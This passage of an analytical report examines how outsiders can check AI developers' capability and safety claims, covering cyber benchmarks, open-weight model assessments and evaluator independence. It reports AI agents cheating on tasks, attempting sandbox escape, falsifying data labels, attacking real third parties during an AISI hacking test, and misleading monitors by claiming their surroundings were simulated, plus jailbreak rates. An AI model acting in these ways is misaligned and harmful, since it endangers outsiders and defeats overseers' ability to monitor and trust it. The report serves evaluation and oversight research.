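Even this estimate is rough, because Opus 4.8 took over some tasks halfway through, so the result can't be attributed to either model alone. The published figures also don't match exactly. If 35% of tasks had gone to Opus 4.8 and passed at the reported rate of 17.6%, the composite would be 21.0%, so the evaluators probably used slightly different sets of tasks for different figures.

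### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

Outsiders who can't test a restricted model can still collect what others have published about it. Epoch AI did this for Mythos Preview in June 2026, after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit for a known flaw, two skills that are easy to confuse.

For exploits, Epoch AI gathered scores on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks from AISI's charts, developers' system cards, public leaderboards and research papers. It had to read some of the scores off published plots. It then combined them into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

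There are other reasons for caution besides the wide interval. Most of the benchmarks used a model's success rate on single attempts, but a few counted a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeded. Epoch AI also had to guess the highest possible score on some tests. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% of them permit the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treated 65%, or about 584, as a perfect score. It found that the results weren't sensitive to this choice as long as the cap was at least 50%. Epoch AI couldn't include one of AISI's most striking results in the index, the first completions of the "Cooling Tower" range, because AISI hadn't published the model's average number of steps.

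The review also explained why well-informed people had disagreed. Some published scores came from an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. The version that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April was much stronger. People who saw little difference from GPT-5.5 weren't necessarily wrong, but they were describing a version that Anthropic never released. Several benchmarks in the early comparisons were also nearly saturated, so the gap became clear only when harder ones came out. The name of the index could also mislead, because Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview used an in-house version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Anthropic had to revise the naming a day later to distinguish it from the public one.

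Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding flaws, because no unsaturated benchmark measured that skill. It looked instead at the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations, which were about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. If spending on the search had risen tenfold, for example, a 3.6-fold increase in findings would mean fewer flaws found per dollar than before.

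The partners' reports were mostly enthusiastic, although Epoch AI warns that companies with free credits aren't neutral. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. The result suggests that earlier AI tools were already good at finding flaws, but it may also mean that curl had few flaws left. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Settling the question would require testing the old and new models on the same code with the same budget, which Epoch AI couldn't do without access to Mythos.

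Epoch AI's review was independent, but much of its evidence came from tests that were not. Anthropic produced many of the Mythos scores itself and chose most of the organisations that produced the others. A review like this can correct a misleading interpretation, but it can't provide results from tests that the developer never allowed.

### Which system card results others can reproduce

Outsiders can also check a system card by asking which of its results they could reproduce. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises such a check by the Norwegian research institute's AI security centre. Researchers there compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results.

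Simula identifies four obstacles to reproducing Anthropic's results. Some results depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary evaluation methods, very large computing budgets, or configurations that the public API doesn't offer. Some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others. A developer could publish its testing framework, and an outsider with enough money could match the computing budget. But nobody can reproduce a score from Mythos with its safeguards lifted unless Anthropic provides that version.

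According to Simula, OpenAI and Google have similar disclosure habits, and Anthropic discloses more than either about comparisons with competitors and about contamination. A model is contaminated if its training data included the questions it is later tested on. However, Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated data. Outsiders can't make up for missing details by repeating the test, because contamination inflates the score no matter who runs it. They need either information about the training data or new questions.

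Simula's researchers also objected that Anthropic's card gave two regressions little emphasis and placed them beneath a reassuring headline. AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and the card also reported that the model was less resistant to malicious instructions hidden in other text. The researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Outsiders can make this sort of criticism without access to the model, but only if the developer has published the bad results.

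### Models that anyone can download

Outsiders can establish much more about a model when its developer publishes the weights. They can run the model on their own computers, inspect its internal activity, fine-tune it and attack it for as long as they like. Test questions stay private because the developer never receives them. The developer also cannot withdraw or retune a copy that someone has already downloaded, so another tester can repeat the work years later. Published weights give outsiders nearly the white-box access that evaluators rarely get for closed models, although the training data and internal test reports usually remain secret.

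Outside groups published at least four assessments of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in about six weeks, and none of them needed Z.ai's permission. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute published theirs by the end of October.

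Irregular's results were mixed. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). But Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model also violated instructions in separate tests. The Japanese institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

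In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic benefits from this comparison because it sells a competing product and restricts its own most capable models. But anyone who distrusts the figures for GLM-5.3 can download the weights and check.

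Not everyone can run the largest open models, because they need a great deal of hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, the memory of about 20 high-end AI chips.

Outsiders can also learn less from promised weights than from published ones. When Moonshot launched the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits, and it promised the weights for 4 November. Outsiders could already run public benchmarks through the API, so Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, slightly overstates the problem by saying that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights came out. But it takes deeper access, such as fine-tuning the weights, to tell whether low scores mean that the ability is gone or only suppressed.

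### How CAISI tests Chinese models

In early December 2026, the assessment of GLM-5.3 was the newest evaluation of a Chinese model listed by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI had explained its method and published detailed scores for the previous model in July, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

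CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that one to its customers. It first reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to make sure that neither the compression nor a configuration error had lowered performance. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, including a special prompt for mathematics tests, on which scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. CAISI limited most coding and hacking tasks to 500,000 or 1 million tokens, with input tokens counting for less than output tokens. ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for a browser component, allowed 300 messages per task.

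These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

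CAISI combined its benchmarks using item response theory, a method educational testers developed for exams. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time. The method can compare models that took somewhat different sets of tests, but it assumes one number captures a model's ability. That seems only roughly true, since in the table GPT-5.5 beats Mythos Preview on hacking challenges but loses clearly on ExploitBench.

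On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability lay roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own private benchmark. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by only about 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but by 36 on PortBench. Contamination could explain some of that difference, but so could the kind of work that PortBench requires.

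GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it through the emails, calendar entries and documents it was reading. CAISI warns that its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs the weights themselves can remove the safeguards.

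The comparison with American models still depended on their developers, because CAISI measured those models' capabilities using versions the public can't get, with classifiers and other system-level safeguards disabled. An outsider could therefore repeat the GLM-5.2 tests in the table, but would have to test Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their classifiers on and couldn't test Mythos Preview at all.

In its comparison of open and closed models the same month, AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. On cyber ranges, however, GLM-5.2 matched only the older Opus 4.5, about seven months behind the closed frontier. The two institutes work together, so they aren't entirely independent, but their close agreement makes a simple mistake by either one unlikely.

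### Criticism of the government tests

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly in July and published the results on the 23rd, a few days before the weights were due. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. On the 32-step range "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the range in one of ten attempts.

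CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench two weeks earlier. The weights hadn't changed, so the difference of almost 3 points must come from the setup or from chance. This variation is a reason not to read too much into the 8-point gap between the two Chinese models. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was even less certain, because it rested only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

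The institutes compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models but did not name those models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the American models averaged 76.2% against Kimi K3's 32.2%. Other testers can check Kimi K3's score but not the American average, since they don't know which models to run.

An anonymous Hacker News commenter complained that AISI's tests underestimate what unusual models can do, and that Kimi K3 needs a lot of tokens. The comment is weak evidence by itself, but the complaint is plausible because AISI has found that larger token budgets raise scores on hacking tasks. Once the model's weights are public, a critic can settle the question by repeating the test with a larger budget.

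CAISI also has political interests. When it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre has since been renamed, and its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among its tasks. There are some signs that these interests haven't determined its results. CAISI described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and as apparently harder to hijack than other Chinese models. Its estimate of the Chinese lag also varied from model to model, and in April it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. More importantly, other people can check its scores on public benchmarks,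 though not on PortBench or the safeguard tests, which CAISI keeps private to prevent contamination or misuse.

The tests may also be aimed at the wrong things. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A backdoor is an obvious example. CAISI's official tasks include looking for backdoors, but its assessment of GLM-5.2 covered capabilities, hijacking and refusals. Researchers don't need Z.ai's permission to search the model's weights for a backdoor.

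## Comparing how successive models behave

Testers measure a model's propensity for misconduct by putting it in the same situation many times and reporting the share of runs that contain any action they count as misconduct. They can test its predecessor the same way to see whether behaviour has improved, but the rate depends so heavily on the situation, the instructions and the safeguards that two competent tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra overstepped its limits far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in AISI's simulations, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

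### Deciding what counts as misconduct

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model takes a shortcut to its goal that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules. Hacking tests need a definition like this because the model is supposed to hack, so only its choice of target or method can be wrong. An AI monitor labels the transcripts. AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

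The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives some of the cheating rates, each from 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1.2-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol has a standard error of about 2 points, so it doesn't show that either model behaves better. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and thinks a developer's training methods matter more.

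Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. The models in AISI's tests didn't consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of a real incident involving Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A new model could therefore score better than its predecessor just by writing more convincing excuses.

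*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat that software can detect automatically, so it does not rely on a judge. This makes the count of cheats more reliable, but the count leaves out any other cheats a model may find.

### AISI's incident in July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that were beyond the scope of the test and aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and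 AISI found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that AISI did not name the other five models. Comparing Mythos 5's 17 actions with Sol's 2 exaggerates the difference between them, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Counting runs is fairer. Such actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of 35 Sol runs, a difference with a p-value of about 0.02 on Fisher's test.

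Even that overstates the evidence, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Such contact can greatly change behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that in simulated networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

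AISI's setup also contributed to the behaviour. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules, although other agents overstepped even with correct instructions. The 21% rate therefore applies to a hard hacking task with open internet access, no classifiers and vague limits. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

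### Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 five weeks after the incident, without a test by AISI. The best public evidence on whether the new model would do the same thing comes from simulations that Anthropic published in early September. Anthropic had discovered four incidents of its own, in which Claude models got into real third-party systems during hacking tests, and it built the simulations to recreate the behaviour in those incidents and in AISI's incident.

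In the main scenario, the model has to capture a flag on a simulated network, which it can only do by going outside the stated scope. An automated auditor simulates the rest of the world and adapts to what the model does. A run counts against the model if the model takes at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The second scenario gives the model ordinary technical work that it can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in. The third is a simplified version of an incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, during a hacking test.

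| Share of runs with misconduct | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the flag task | 22% | 39% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox | 48% | 35% | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fall from 82% to 33% is too large to be luck. Anthropic reports 150 runs, but it's unclear whether that is the number for each model or the total for all eight. Even if it is the total, which would mean about 19 runs per model, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors.

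However, Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly, which makes the improvement less impressive. Mythos 5.1 did no better on the flag task than Opus 5, and had a higher rate than the much older Opus 4.7. Its perfect score on the sandbox test is more impressive, since every other model in the comparison sometimes tried to get out. The ranking also depends on the scenario. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but the older Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own chart, at 70%.

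The new model's improvement seems unlikely to come entirely from Anthropic training it to pass. Anthropic attributes much of the misconduct to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, yet the rate fell in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

The comparison supports the claim that Mythos 5.1 behaves better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulations, but it doesn't show how much better Mythos 5.1 would do on AISI's test. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 82% of runs in Anthropic's flag task and 21% in AISI's challenge, so changing the setup made more difference than changing the model. Anthropic expects its rates to be higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor tries to provoke misconduct. Anthropic also doesn't know how often the conditions that provoke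 misconduct occur in real use.

To replicate the comparison, an outside tester would need access to both models with their cyber classifiers off, which rules out the public Fable 5.1. The tester would have to use the same setup for both, check whether the task could be solved within the rules, and read the models' reasoning. The test would also need a realistic substitute for the open internet, since nobody should repeat the original conditions.

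If Mythos 5.1 improved on AISI's challenge by the same proportion as in Anthropic's simulation, the rate would fall from 21% to about 8%. To have an 80% chance of finding that difference statistically significant, a tester would also need about 125 runs of each model, nearly three times as many as AISI ran with Mythos 5.

Outsiders can already do part of this work. Anthropic has released Petri, a version of its auditing software, and the full transcript of its most serious Mythos 5 incident. Anyone can replay that transcript with a model they have access to, but outsiders still depend on Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.1.

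### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's figures for Astra and Sol show how much one model's rate can vary between tests. The figures below come from OpenAI, except those for the data labels, which Apollo Research tested.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct in simulated internal coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Unintended outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
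| The same tasks, with a policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Trying to get around a warning or refusal | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |

Sol's rate ranges from about one run in 740 to almost two in three. Most of these tests are deliberately difficult, so the high rates don't describe ordinary use. The coding simulation is closer to ordinary use, because OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its own staff and had both models redo the last turn. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, so its behaviour didn't improve in every respect.

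On the office tasks, Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy but 2.7 times with it, because the policy helped Sol much more. Users get the policy by default, so the smaller gap is more relevant to them, while the larger gap better reflects how the models behave without explicit rules.

Simulations that AISI published on 28 September produced the opposite ranking. AISI placed Astra in a difficult hacking test where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install, and found that Astra carried them out more often than previous OpenAI models did.

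When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). A tester who gave the old model the vague instructions and the new model the clear ones could therefore report a 30-fold improvement even if the models were identical.

Astra rarely overstepped through inattention. According to OpenAI, it considered the scope of the task in every transcript in a subset AISI examined. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research unprompted and found no instances of this.

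OpenAI's planted-target test measured similar behaviour, and Astra's rate was zero. But OpenAI had hidden a second copy of the answer in the testing infrastructure, so a model that attacked it was cheating on the test, whereas in AISI's simulation the route to success was through outside software projects. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and Astra may have learned to leave test infrastructure alone without learning to do the same with other people's software. Both results can be accurate, but neither shows that Astra generally respects limits better or worse than its predecessor.

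### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests. One benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

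The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Twenty-five scenarios with five runs each would make 125 runs, so 0.8% would be a single cheating run, and the true rate could be almost 4%. The real number of runs is probably higher, since 1.1% of 125 isn't a whole number. Either way, the test easily distinguishes GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not reliably from each other.

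Gray Swan's 0.8% doesn't contradict AISI's 12%. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, and Gray Swan tested a version released more than two months later. AISI set a hacking exercise that seemed almost impossible, while Gray Swan used everyday work. OpenAI's safeguards would normally interrupt hacking, so AISI presumably tested without them, whereas Gray Swan tests the models that developers release.

The tracker can still provide evidence about more serious misconduct. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes its title from the main argument for caring about small cheats. Anthropic's Hugging Face scenario provides some support for that argument. None of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated site, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. But a model that rarely cheats on everyday work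 may still overstep when it gets stuck on a hard problem.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. OpenAI worked with it to test how well Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in other text, and published the favourable results in Astra's system card. The tracker's changelog mentions a "Meta credit" on the cheating benchmark, which suggests that Meta contributed to it in some way. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan offers $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading companies' models. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, and nothing suggests that it adjusted the scores to please anyone. But it keeps the test items private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't easily check its ranking, which puts one of its partners first.

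### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its measured rate of misconduct will be lower than its real one. A newer model that is better at spotting tests will then look better behaved, even if nothing else has changed.

Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 mentioned being tested in 27.7% of samples, and GPT-6 Astra in 41.1% at the same level of reasoning effort. Suppose the models suspect a test at those rates, and each misbehaves in 10% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. GPT-5.5 would then misbehave in 7.2% of all runs and GPT-6 Astra in 5.9%. The tester would report that misbehavior fell by almost a fifth, but only because the newer model suspected a test more often.

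Apollo had three days to test Astra, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Test awareness at the rates Apollo measured could not explain a difference that large, because Astra would have to hold back in more than 99% of the runs in which Sol would have falsified labels. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way, given its test awareness and the short testing period. Apollo also couldn't compare Astra's awareness with Sol's, because it never had access to Sol's reasoning.

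OpenAI tried to correct for the models' awareness of being tested in its coding simulation. Astra showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. After excluding every task on which either model showed signs, OpenAI still counted about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This gives some reassurance that the awareness the models wrote down does not explain the difference. However, Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and includes less incriminating information in it, so a lack of written signs is weaker evidence that Astra was unaware of the test.

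Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse, because models in hacking exercises may attack when they think nobody real can get hurt. Anthropic found that in every run of the flag task that contained a severely harmful action, the model had treated something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5.1 treated things as fake less often than Mythos 5, which may account for part of its improvement. AISI has the same difficulty with Astra, which sometimes correctly noticed mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it can tell that the target is simulated, the 12% is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

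However, a model's statement that its surroundings are fake isn't a reliable excuse. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while attacking real systems. In AISI's incident, according to iTnews, an agent reasoned that the GitHub site it was using was probably real, then apparently treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

Apollo's difficulty with Astra is a strong argument for white-box access. A tester who can see the model's internal activity could look for unexpressed suspicion, suppress it, and rerun the scenario to see whether the behaviour changes.

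To use this remedy, testers would need a reliable way to recognise suspicion inside the model, the same access to the predecessor as to the new model, and more time than the three days Apollo had. Suppressing the suspicion might also disturb other behaviour that they want to measure. Anthropic has complete access to Mythos 5, yet its study of the model's internal activity only "weakly suggested" that some of what the model wrote was inconsistent with its internal state.

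Anthropic learned more by restarting its models partway through the incident transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 took some action against its real target in about 69% of restarts, but in none when a note from the operator prohibited access. A trusted outsider could run the same experiments without access to the models' internals if the developer let it restart both the old and new models from any point in a transcript, with the models' reasoning intact.

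## How the choice of testers and the terms of publication affect the evidence

A developer can shape the public evidence about a model, and leave readers too confident in it, even when every sentence in the tester's report is true. Before a test, it can choose a tester who is unlikely to find problems, set a narrow question, supply an early checkpoint or allow only a few days. Afterwards, it can ask for changes to the draft, delay the report or refuse permission to publish it. It may also be paying for the work, and it decides whether the tester gets access to the next model.

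### How much a clean report should reassure

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. The developer lets in a tester who would find the flaw 60% of the time if it existed, and who never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the flaw, and the tester would miss it in 80 of them. The 800 models without the flaw would also get clean reports. So 80 of the 880 clean reports would be about models with the flaw, and a clean report should lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 9%.

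If the developer had chosen a tester who would find the flaw only 20% of the time, 160 of the 200 flawed models would get clean reports. A clean report should then lower the estimated chance of a flaw only from 20% to about 17% (160 of 960 clean reports), though it might look just as thorough as a stronger tester's report.

Now suppose the developer uses the better tester but blocks half of the adverse reports. The tester finds the flaw in 120 of the 200 flawed models, but readers hear about only 60 of them. The other 140 flawed models look clean, so the estimated chance that a clean-looking model has the flaw should fall to about 15% (140 out of 940). This assumes that readers can't tell a blocked report from a clean one, for example because the system card names the tester and mentions no problem.

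Let p be the reader's initial estimate of the probability that a model has a flaw, d the chance that the tester finds the flaw if it exists, and b the share of adverse reports that the developer blocks. The tester's effective detection rate is e = d(1 − b), and the reader's estimate after an apparently clean result is p(1 − e) / (1 − pe). If a tester finds 60% of flaws and the developer blocks half of the adverse reports, an apparently clean result is as informative as one from a tester who finds 30% of flaws and publishes everything.

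A developer can also hire several testers and publish only the results it likes. The table includes this case, assuming that the testers miss flaws independently of each other.

| Arrangement | Flawed models that look clean, out of 200 | Chance of a flaw after an apparently clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One 60% tester, everything published | 80 | 9% |
| One 20% tester, everything published | 160 | 17% |
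| One 60% tester, half of adverse reports blocked | 140 | 15% |
| Three 60% testers, one clean report published if there is one | 157 | 16% |
| Three 60% testers, everything published, all clean | 13 | 2% |

Hiring three good testers can give readers much better or much worse evidence than hiring one. Readers who see one clean report and don't know about the other two testers will think the chance of a flaw is 9% when it is 16%.

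Readers could correct for much of this if they knew which tests had taken place. When a developer announces a test and no report appears, the silence is some evidence that the tester found a problem. It isn't proof, because clean reports also go missing for innocent reasons. If 30% of clean reports never appear, and blocking by the developer raises that share to 50% for adverse reports, silence should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the tester found a problem from 20% to about 29%. Announcing every outside test in advance would therefore help readers even if developers kept the right to block reports.

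The assumption that testers raise no false alarms is optimistic. If testers wrongly report a flaw in 10% of sound models, 80 of the 200 adverse reports are mistaken, so an adverse report has only a 60% chance of being correct. If developers review the drafts and correct half of the mistakes without suppressing any real findings, this chance rises to 75%. Letting developers review drafts can therefore improve the evidence if they can correct errors but can't veto accurate findings.

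### Who sets the question

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of third-party assessment. In independent evaluations, testers apply their own methods to a model. In methodology reviews, reviewers examine OpenAI's methods and results. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks and fill in surveys about how much it helped. These assessments are likely to produce different findings.

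OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, its models with public weights. To learn whether a malicious user could fine-tune them into something dangerous, it fine-tuned them for the worst case itself, then spent several weeks showing outside assessors the method and results. OpenAI argued that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat such work, which is plausible. The assessors did change the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. But reviewers can find an experiment's weaknesses more easily than they can discover a problem it wasn't designed to detect.

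A developer can also influence an ordinary test by supplying its contents. When AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, it measured success on malicious requests that OpenAI had provided, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Using OpenAI's requests means that both organisations count the same failures, and it didn't stop AISI from finding the jailbreak. But if AISI had found nothing, readers would have learned little about harmful requests that OpenAI had left off its list.

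The choice of checkpoint has the same effect. In a survey answer published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. That is better than supplying only an early checkpoint, as long as each result is labelled with the checkpoint it came from.

### Payment and future access

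OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, either directly or with credits for using its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to please the developer. But a testing firm that earns much of its income from a few developers still has a reason to avoid annoying them.

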